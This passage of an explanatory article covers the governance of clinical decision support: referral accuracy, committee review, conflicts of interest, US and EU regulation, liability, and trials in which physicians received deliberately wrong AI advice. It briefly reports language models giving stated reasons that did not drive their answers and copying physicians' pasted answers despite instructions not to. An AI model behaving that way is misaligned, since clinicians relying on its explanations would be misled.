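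Only the headache cases really tested whether the system could avoid unnecessary referrals, because 30 of the 128 patients did not need one. Of the patients the system referred, 82% needed it, compared with 77% if it had referred everyone. These figures imply that it wrongly referred 21 or 22 of the 30.

Choosing the correct pathway, such as an emergency department instead of a routine appointment, was harder still. Deng and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. They report 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache (0.47 in the paper's abstract). The system often made mistakes with negatives, such as a note that the patient "denies neurological deficits". It also had trouble with timing, such as pain that began within 12 weeks but had not improved after one to six weeks. Since the trees put urgent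 conditions first, one wrong "yes" near the top could end the process before the system reached the right branch.

The researchers consider the tendency to refer safe, but acknowledge that unnecessary referrals lengthen waits and expose patients to avoidable tests. Their argument is reasonable when a brain haemorrhage is possible, but a hospital that earns money from each referral should not be the only judge of it.

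The test was also weak because its notes came from the same trees that the system followed. If a tree misstated the guideline, the notes would repeat the mistake and the system would get credit for agreeing with it. Three clinicians reviewed ten notes from each guideline, but the notes were tidier than real records. The team also did not report how a model would have done with the guideline text in its prompt instead of the tree, so the benefit of the tree is unknown.

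Results were best for prostate cancer, largely because its guideline depends on laboratory values. A hospital hardly needs a language model to check those, since ordinary code can compare an eGFR with a threshold of 45 correctly every time. The model can then be used only to read free text, where there may be no better option.

### What the committee decides

In many hospitals, a CDS committee approves the rules. A sensible committee includes physicians and nurses from the departments that will see the advice, a pharmacist, the informatics staff who build the rules, someone who can judge a statistical model, and someone responsible for patient safety. A patient representative can help judge how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. Finance staff should supply the information the committee needs from them in writing, but should not vote on clinical questions.

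Before approving the metformin rule, the committee should see the guideline sentence next to the code, the coder's list of choices, the rule's results on past records (including the patients it missed), and the expected number of alerts per clinician per day. It also needs to know the rule's likely effect on revenue and spending. With only a screenshot of the alert, the committee can judge little more than its wording.

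Live testing can come before the final vote. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* reports that NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months without showing their advice to clinicians. It then shows the alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told TechTarget that hospitals should decide which measures they hope to improve before they switch a tool on, and that this is "often not done carefully". Deciding early makes it harder to choose a measure later because it makes the tool look good.

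A threshold change should get the same scrutiny as a new tool because it can affect as many patients. Suppose the head of the kidney department asks the committee to lower the threshold for a specialist referral prompt from 10% to 6% because two patients with scores of 7% and 8% recently needed dialysis without ever having seen a specialist. Her concern is genuine, but two memorable cases are weak evidence about everyone who scores between 6% and 10%. The committee should ask what happened to all the patients in that range, how many extra referrals the change would produce and whether the department has room for them.

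Her department also earns a fee for each visit. She may still be right, and the committee needs her expertise, but she should declare the interest, answer questions and leave the vote to others. A different person should then make the change in the software, and a third should check it.

The log entry should give the old and new values, the date and time, the reason, the evidence, the expected effect, and the names of the people who requested, approved and made the change. The hospital also has to keep the old version so an auditor can reconstruct what a physician saw on a given day. For a language model, this means storing the prompt, the document library and the exact model version.

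In an emergency, a designated clinician should be able to switch off a dangerous rule at once, as long as the committee reviews the decision within a few days. Switching a rule on can wait for the normal process.

### Whose interests to declare

Committee members should declare consulting fees, shares, research grants and royalties from any company that the decision might affect, including competitors of the company under discussion. They should also declare departmental income, as the referral example shows, and the hospital's own interests, such as a stake in the vendor or a share of sales from a tool it helped develop. The hospital's interests affect the whole committee, so an outside reviewer is a better safeguard than asking individual members to leave the room.

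The guideline writers' conflicts of interest are easy to overlook because the writers never attend the meeting. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, recommended that people with conflicts make up only a minority of a guideline panel and that the chair have none. The coder can compare the guideline's disclosures with Open Payments, a federal database of payments from drug and device companies to physicians, but it generally doesn't include payments from software vendors.

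If most members of a guideline panel had ties to a company whose drug they recommend, the recommendation may still be right, since the leading experts on a drug often work with its manufacturer. The committee can check the recommendation against the trial results or a guideline from a panel with fewer ties. It should record what it finds with the rule, because a citation alone makes the advice look more independent than it may be.

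### When the hospital can't read the rule

Hospitals buy many of their tools, and a vendor may keep the logic secret.

| | Rule that the hospital writes | Vendor's tool that the hospital can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A pharmacist can read and dispute every condition | The hospital sees only what goes in and what comes out |
| Testing | On the hospital's own patients, often by a small team | Perhaps on many hospitals' patients, who may differ from this hospital's |
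| Changes | The committee decides | The vendor may change the tool in an update |
| Financial interests | The hospital's own income and budget | The vendor's sales and sponsors, plus the hospital's interests if it can adjust the settings |
| Errors | The hospital can fix them quickly but has to find them itself | Another hospital may find them first, but only the vendor can fix them |

Writing rules in-house is not always safer. A small hospital may have only one person who understands its rules, and that person may leave. A vendor with hundreds of customers has more chances to notice a fault. But a hospital that can read its rules doesn't have to rely on anyone else's description of them.

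A hospital can still learn a good deal about a closed tool by testing it on invented patients. If it enters 40 otherwise identical patients, each with a lower eGFR than the last, it can find where the advice changes. It can also change only the patient's insurer, which should not affect a purely clinical recommendation. This works well for fixed rules and less well for language models, whose answers can vary between runs. Testing won't show why the vendor chose a limit or who paid for it, so the hospital has to get that information from the vendor.

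### What US vendors have had to disclose

US federal rules have required vendors to provide some of it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and physicians need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. A rule known as HTI-1 required vendors to meet new decision support requirements by the end of 2024 to keep the basic certification for their record systems.

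ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the details that the software must make available about each predictive tool. They include the developer, who funded the technical work, the tool's purpose and intended patients, known risks, who was in the training data, how the developer addressed fairness and how well the tool performed. People often call this kind of summary a *model card*. Written rules need a shorter summary, with a citation, the developer, the funding source, dates and any use of characteristics such as race or sex. Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools, including risks to safety and fairness.

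The duties covered tools that a vendor had "authored, developed, or explicitly offered" to its customers as part of a certified product, according to ONC (2024). They did not cover a model that a hospital built for itself, though the certified software had to let the hospital record the same details about it.

If filled in honestly, the funding field could have exposed an arrangement like the one at Practice Fusion, a records vendor that took an opioid maker's money to build an alert. But vendors did not have to give the threshold for action or the reason for choosing it. They could also state that information was unavailable on several of the most useful points, including testing on outside data, performance at the customer's own hospital and studies of patient outcomes. A vendor could therefore complete the card without giving a buyer enough information to judge whether the tool worked.

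### The end of those duties

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a broader deregulation of health software. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The proposal received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were.

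ONC removed them anyway in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026. The rule drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, far fewer than the 34 in the proposal, and revises seven others, including the one on decision support. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes both the disclosure and the risk management requirements. The decision support change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

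ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information in the cards. That is plausible, since a busy physician has little use for a description of training data. But the committee choosing the tool does need it, so low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the cards had no value. The gaps in the cards are a better argument for ONC's decision, although they could equally support a stricter rule.

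HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, so hospitals may have to pay for the extra vetting without a discount.

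For decision support based on written rules, certified software must still let users give feedback and let the hospital export it, along with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. An auditor can use these records to study overrides, but the requirement never covered predictive tools.

Hospitals still have duties under the HHS anti-discrimination rule, but they will find it harder to learn whether a vendor's model uses race or sex. In their contracts, they can ask for the old disclosures, the threshold, notice of changes and permission to test. A large hospital system will probably get most of this, but a small rural hospital may not. Both would do well to save copies of the existing cards. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

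### Voluntary guidance and actual practice

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. The Coalition has also published a model card template, which hospitals can ask vendors to complete.

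Many hospitals have relied heavily on vendors. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Among hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. The answers were self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough study to a quick look at a vendor's chart. The survey was also too early to provide much evidence about language models.

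### Signs of weak governance in the records

An auditor should start with the live software, because the committee's list won't include rules that bypassed the committee. She can pick 20 alerts that physicians saw last week and ask for the approval file for each. A missing file is the clearest sign of trouble. An approval dated after the launch is nearly as bad, because it means the committee approved an alert that physicians were already using.

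Next, she can compare the software's settings with those in the minutes. If the committee approved a threshold of 10% and the tool is running at 6%, the log should include the reason for the difference. "Optimised settings" is not an adequate reason, and a shared login in place of a name means nobody can be held responsible. She should also check when changes happened. A cluster just before the end of the financial year, or soon after a sponsorship deal, would justify reading the emails from around those dates.

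Some patterns are suspicious but not conclusive. A committee that has approved every request for three years may have staff who screen out bad proposals beforehand, so the auditor should ask to see some that the staff turned down. A full set of conflict-of-interest forms with nothing declared is hard to believe at a large teaching hospital, and the auditor can check a few names against Open Payments in an afternoon.

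The auditor often learns the most from old rules. She can list every rule that is past its expiry date, cites a guideline that has since been replaced, or belongs to someone who has left the hospital. She can then read the comments physicians typed when they overrode alerts from those rules. If physicians have reported the same mistake for a year and the rule hasn't changed, probably nobody at the hospital is reading the comments.

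## Designing the physician's review

Even a carefully written rule will give bad advice to some patients. The metformin rule doesn't account for whether a woman's two low results both came from weeks when she was ill, or whether she and her kidney specialist have already agreed to continue the drug. Physician review exists to catch such cases. Its ability to do so depends on when the physician sees the advice, what appears next to it, how much time there is to review it, and how much effort it takes to disagree. The hospital makes these choices beforehand.

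### Before the action, after it, or only for exceptions

Review before action means nothing happens until a physician accepts the recommendation. It suits decisions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as stopping a heart drug. Some US states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer denies care on medical grounds. But this review takes a lot of physicians' time and delays simple cases along with difficult ones.

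A hospital can save time by having the software handle routine cases and pass only the exceptions to a physician. A legal paper, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, calls such systems partially automated. The definition of an exception may matter more than the physician's skill, because she never sees the other cases. If the software refers only low-confidence cases, no physician reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a broader set of triggers for closer review, including severe or irreversible harm, urgency, uncertainty and a risk of unfair treatment.

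With review after the fact, the software acts on every case and a physician checks the records later. This is reasonable for reminders about blood tests, since an unnecessary reminder does little harm, but it is a poor safeguard for prescriptions. If physicians check Monday's prescriptions on Friday, a patient may already have taken the wrong dose for four days. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a book chapter on medical AI, therefore treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable to watch.

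### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for how much authority a tool has. Applied to kidney function and metformin, its five levels might look like this:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software charts the patient's eGFR over five years |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose, and the physician writes the order |
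| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order for the lower dose, which goes to the pharmacy once the physician signs |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It orders a repeat blood test by itself whenever a metformin patient's last result is over a year old |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts the patient's diabetes drugs over several months and changes its plan as results arrive |

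The level applies to one task in one workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for drug doses and at A3 for blood tests. Liu and Liu highlight two boundaries. From A1 to A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a person only has to release. From A2 to A3, it begins to act without anyone authorising each case.

A hospital could cross the second boundary without meaning to, for example by adding an "approve all" button to an A2 tool. If a physician signs 30 orders with one click, her signature is on every order, but Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so in practice the tool is working at A3.

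Liu and Liu propose that hospitals downgrade or suspend a tool's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, and they don't treat greater autonomy as a goal. Their paper is a viewpoint and offers no evidence that any tool is safe at a given level. No one has shown that two hospitals would assign the same tool to the same level, either. The scale is still useful to a CDS committee because "a physician stays in the loop" could describe anything from A0 to A2, and the physician's work is very different at each level.

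### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

At A1 and A2, the hospital must also decide whether the physician sees the advice before or after she forms her own view. If she sees it first, she may anchor on it, meaning that she starts from its answer and adjusts too little. If she forms her own view first, she can compare the advice with it, but the review may take longer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Each physician listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a system prompt to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

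Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.1 to 16 points. The group also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688, but this difference was not statistically significant.

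The order of answering also affected the AI. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had been given them, but in only 3% of the cases where it had not. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to disregard the physician's answers. The AI's answer is much less useful as a second opinion if the physician's answers influence it.

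Designers can avoid this problem by running the model on the case first and hiding the result until the physician has committed to an answer. The trial did not test that arrangement.

The trial also doesn't show whether consulting the AI first or second is safer when the AI is wrong. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), so anchoring on its answers usually helped. Anchoring on a worse tool would lower physicians' scores, which is why researchers also run trials with deliberately wrong advice. Even in this trial, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of the cases where physicians consulted the AI second.

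For routine use, a hospital could reasonably show physicians the advice first, except in a random sample of cases where they would record their own judgment before seeing it. This would take some time, but without that record, an auditor can't tell whether a physician who accepted the advice agreed with it or merely went along with it.

Physicians with AI help did not outperform the AI alone, and some people conclude that review makes care worse. A 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argues that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians with AI at "cognitive medical functions". Its authors include the chief executive of an AI health company, a venture capitalist and academics.

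A reviewer who changes more right answers than wrong ones does harm patients. But the cases in the trial came with the history, examination and test results already written down. In a clinic, the physician has to obtain these, and she may know things that aren't in the record. Higher diagnostic accuracy would also not settle how much risk a patient wants to take, or whether the tool's ranking serves the patient or the hospital's budget.

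### What appears beside the advice

A reviewer needs to see the facts most likely to make the advice wrong. For the metformin alert, these are the two eGFR results with their dates, the limit and its source, and any expected information that is missing. If the tool uses a predicted risk, it should show both the risk and the threshold, since a tool with a 9.1% threshold may give the same recommendation for patients at 10% and 40% risk. It should also state any allowance for cost.

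A physician can read only so much. The FDA advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make the rest available on request. The software should show the date of the blood test upfront, but it can put a description of the training data behind a link.

The tool may not need to recommend anything. Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds* describes a British project in which researchers examined six AI decision support tools with clinicians and patients. The clinicians preferred a tool that highlighted relevant data, such as risk scores, without telling them what to do. But a physician may still miss things with a tool she prefers. Showing only data also leaves her to notice the problem herself, which is a poor way to prevent a dangerous drug interaction.

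### How easy it is to disagree

Suppose a physician can accept a recommendation with one click, but to refuse it she has to choose a reason from a menu, type an explanation and confirm it. If refusing takes 40 seconds longer, a busy physician has a reason to accept advice she doubts. The metformin rule avoids this by giving her three options, which are to continue, reduce or stop the drug, and each can take one click.

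Typed reasons help auditors, so a hospital shouldn't abandon them altogether. It can ask for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, including acceptances. It can also offer a third answer, "I can't tell", which sends the case to a pharmacist or a colleague. Without that option, the physician has to either approve advice she doesn't understand or reject advice that may be right.

Pressure can also come from outside the software. If managers rank physicians by how often they follow a tool, or send each override to the department head, physicians will learn to accept its advice. The hospital should keep override data out of pay and performance reviews unless someone has read the charts and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

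Some actions are dangerous enough to justify making warnings against them hard to override. For example, a hospital might require a pharmacist's agreement before anyone prescribes metformin to a patient with an eGFR below 30. It should reserve such barriers for rules that are almost always right, and provide a quick way around them in an emergency.

### How many recommendations a physician can review

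Suppose a hospital assigns one physician to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so she has

28,800 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds

for each one. This assumes that she takes no breaks, sees no patients and never answers the phone. With an hour of breaks, she has 63 seconds. If 20 of the 400 cases then need ten minutes each, the other 380 get about 35 seconds each.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's answer first took 631 seconds per case. At that pace, 400 cases would take about 70 hours, which is nearly nine physicians each working an eight-hour day. Checking a metformin dose should be much quicker, because the trial's cases were full diagnostic exercises with written answers. But one physician reviewing all 400 cases in a day would have 72 seconds for each, barely enough to open a chart, find the relevant results and read a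 recent note, let alone call the patient.

A hospital can calculate the staff it needs before it launches a tool:

reviewers = recommendations per day × seconds per review ÷ seconds in a working day

If a trial run shows that a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing 400 recommendations takes 800 minutes, or the work of 1.7 reviewers in an eight-hour day. A hospital with only one reviewer has to find another, reduce the number of recommendations, or review only some of them.

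Having a physician review only some of the software's recommendations does not always reduce the number of mistakes that reach patients. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 400 recommendations are wrong, and a physician who reviews all 400 at 72 seconds each catches 10 of the mistakes. The hospital then has the software select 100 recommendations for her to review, which gives her almost five minutes for each. If the selection includes 12 of the wrong recommendations and she catches 10, she has caught about 83% of the mistakes she reviewed, up from 50%. But 10 mistakes still reach patients, because she missed two and nobody reviewed the other eight. If the selection had included 18 of the mistakes and she had caught 15, the same 83%, only five would have reached patients.

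The hospital can't know how good the selection is unless someone also checks the cases left out. Adding 20 random cases a day from the other 300 would still leave the physician four minutes for each review. Over 20 working days, she would check 400 of these cases. If eight in every 300 were wrong, the sample would contain about 11 mistakes, which is enough to show that the selection has a problem.

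### The US test for exempt software

A physician's ability to review advice also affects whether the FDA regulates the tool. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The metformin alert should meet all four, and the FDA gives examples of tools that don't.

| Criterion | Metformin alert | Tool that fails |
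|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Uses separate laboratory results | Software that reads the electrical trace of a heartbeat |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | Uses results, prescriptions and drug labelling | Software that works from a file of a patient's genetic variants (it also fails the first criterion) |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Asks the prescriber to choose what to do | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
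| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | Shows both results and dates, and should also cite the labelling | A mammogram follow-up tool that does not explain which information it used |

The law's fourth criterion bears on the design of review. The developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers explain the tool's purpose, the patients it is for, the information it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is known and unknown about the particular patient.

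The developer of the hypothetical mammogram tool tells physicians that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. That disclosure is fairly detailed, but physicians still can't tell which data the tool used from the patient's record, which variables influenced its advice, or whether the training cases resembled their own patients. The FDA would therefore regulate the tool.

Another example is a ranked list of cancer drugs, which qualifies partly because the software gives the basis for the ranking. By the same reasoning, the alert that put glipizide first should show physicians that it ranked the drugs by price.

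Tools for urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. Yet Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) reports that hospitals widely used the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA clearance, although it missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one outside study. Developers generally judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, so the FDA may not have checked whether a given product qualifies.

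The physician with 72 seconds per case is also short of time, but her hospital's staffing doesn't change the tool's intended use. The software can be exempt because a physician could review its advice, even if the physicians who use it don't realistically have time to, and only the hospital can correct that.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 but kept much of the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

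The main change concerns tools that make a single recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Under this *enforcement discretion*, the software remains a device in principle, and the agency can change this policy.

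The cardiovascular and lung transplant models among the FDA's examples benefit from this policy, but a cardiovascular tool that predicts events in the next 24 hours does not. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't make clear how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must reach to qualify.

It's also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although physicians can often choose between several. The 78-year-old woman on metformin has several reasonable alternatives too. If her physician sees only glipizide, the physician can check that it is safe but has nothing to compare it with. A list of options would make the review more useful, even where the FDA no longer requires one.

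The revision also asks for less detail under the fourth criterion, including in the summary of the tool's method, which should be pitched at a level that suits its users. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, welcome this because developers found the earlier disclosures almost impossible to provide. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can harm patients without proper validation. The FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment.

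On 29 January, the FDA replaced the new guidance with a corrected version. The correction, which the FDA describes as minor, deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages to match the changes of 6 January. Urgent tools are still devices, and the policy on single recommendations stayed the same.

### The European test

EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a physician can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and an independent body must assess most of it before sale. If such software uses AI, the AI Act generally classes it as high-risk.

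Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny.

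According to Cognizant, Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but a hospital that gave its reviewer 72 seconds would struggle to argue that her oversight was effective if the work plainly needed longer.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and the 2027 date applies to a separate list of uses, such as systems that triage emergency patients. Existing medical device law still applies in the meantime.

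### Can anyone review the basis of a language model's advice?

The US and European tests both rest on the assumption that a person can understand advice well enough to reject it. There are good arguments for and against this assumption when the advice comes from a language model.

The argument that physicians can check an AI's advice starts from how they already check advice from colleagues. A physician who consults a kidney specialist can't inspect the specialist's brain, but she can ask for reasons, read the guideline and check the facts against the chart. A language model can supply the same material. If it recommends a lower dose and cites a passage from the drug's labelling, she can read the passage and see whether it applies. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one participant noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F,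 and the AI's reply acknowledged the mistake. A tool like CPGPrompt also records each question and answer that led to its recommendation.

The opposing argument is that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. In Basu's experiment, every response included a claim that the patient's values had been considered, but the recommendations often barely changed. The physician can't see the system prompt or tell which relevant studies the model left out. Everett and colleagues also found that the same case could produce different recommendations for different physicians. A citation shows her that some evidence supports the advice, but not that the model would give the same advice tomorrow or that no better option was available.

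A physician can often check whether a recommendation is well supported, if she has the time and knows the field. But she can't tell from one answer why the model recommended that treatment over another. Her review may therefore be adequate for catching a wrong dose but nearly useless for detecting a consistent bias towards expensive drugs. To detect that bias, someone at the hospital has to compare many answers.

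The FDA's guidance has no separate test for language models. A developer can reasonably argue that a narrow product that cites its sources meets the fourth criterion. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that answers any question, including urgent ones that leave no time for review.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a physician signs an order, she takes professional responsibility for it. In a US malpractice case, the central question is usually whether she acted as a reasonably careful physician would have. Following the software's recommendation is unlikely to be a sufficient defence, particularly if the chart contained a clear warning. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority for AI.

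It makes sense to hold the physician responsible because she knows the patient and can refuse the advice. The possibility of a lawsuit also gives her a reason to review the advice carefully. And an injured patient needs someone to hold accountable who can't simply blame a machine.

The objection is that signing can make her responsible for things she could not inspect, such as the training data, the threshold or last week's software update. Today Headline reports that researchers at the University of York and their partners warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the legal responsibility for a flawed system. The fourth FDA criterion could make this worse, because a vendor can avoid device regulation by designing its tool for independent review, then argue after an injury that the physician should have caught the mistake.

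In autumn 2026, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility for clinical AI. Its 13 October framework covers AI agents that perform clinical functions and, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A later AMA issue brief gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

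The October principle produces sensible results for the metformin alert. If the alert shows that a blood test is a year old and the physician ignores the date, she is mainly responsible. The hospital is mainly responsible if it removed the date to shorten the alert, and the vendor is if it changed the kidney equation in an update without telling anyone. Responsibility will be harder to assign in real cases. The vendor may have mentioned the change on page 40 of its release notes, and the physician may have had 72 seconds to review each case because the hospital gave her 400.

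*AI liability*, by a different author in Becker's Hospital Review, divides responsibility in more detail. Developers would be responsible for design, data, performance claims and disclosure of updates, and health systems for local testing, training and how the tool fits into clinical work. Clinicians would be responsible for using the tool appropriately, checking its advice in proportion to the risk and documenting their decisions. The article also cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the WHO's European region reported liability standards for AI errors. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, will help patients in the EU because it expressly treats software as a product.

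The AMA went further on 9 November with a new policy to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also says the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. The AMA represents physicians, and its positions are not law.

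Legally protecting physicians who override AI advice would make their review more genuine, since a physician who fears a lawsuit for every override will tend to accept the advice. But overrides can harm patients. In the older study of kidney alerts, researchers judged most of the overrides they reviewed inappropriate, and a law that protected every override would cover those too. A narrower law could protect physicians who had a reason specific to the patient, such as a recent illness that made the blood test unreliable, and leave careless overrides to ordinary malpractice rules.

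## Checking whether physicians catch wrong advice

Regulators rely heavily on physicians to notice an AI's mistakes. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. A hospital can test whether its physicians notice mistakes only by using cases where it knows the right answer. Researchers usually write such cases, show physicians advice that is sometimes wrong, and record the physicians' decisions.

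The test also has to include good advice. A physician who rejects every recommendation will never follow a wrong one, but she will also reject advice that would have corrected her own mistakes.

### Trials with deliberate errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They should have been hard to mislead, because all had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted to. Half could see the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

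*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

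Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the effect is not specific to automation. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human colleague. A confident specialist or a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might mislead a physician just as easily. This matters to a hospital deciding what to teach, because a course about AI addresses only part of the problem if physicians trust any confident advice too much. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

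Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

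Beginners may also benefit little from AI explanations, even correct ones. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made them less accurate, but correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation.

Physicians handled bad advice much better in an experiment on sepsis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every possible plan. The advice came from a model whose recommendations had looked better than the treating physicians' decisions in a test on the records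 of 6,928 patients, though not in some kinds of complex case.

If the physicians had always followed the model's single recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal plan only 31.8% of the time. They actually chose one 56.3% of the time. Physicians without AI did so 47.1% of the time, but chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

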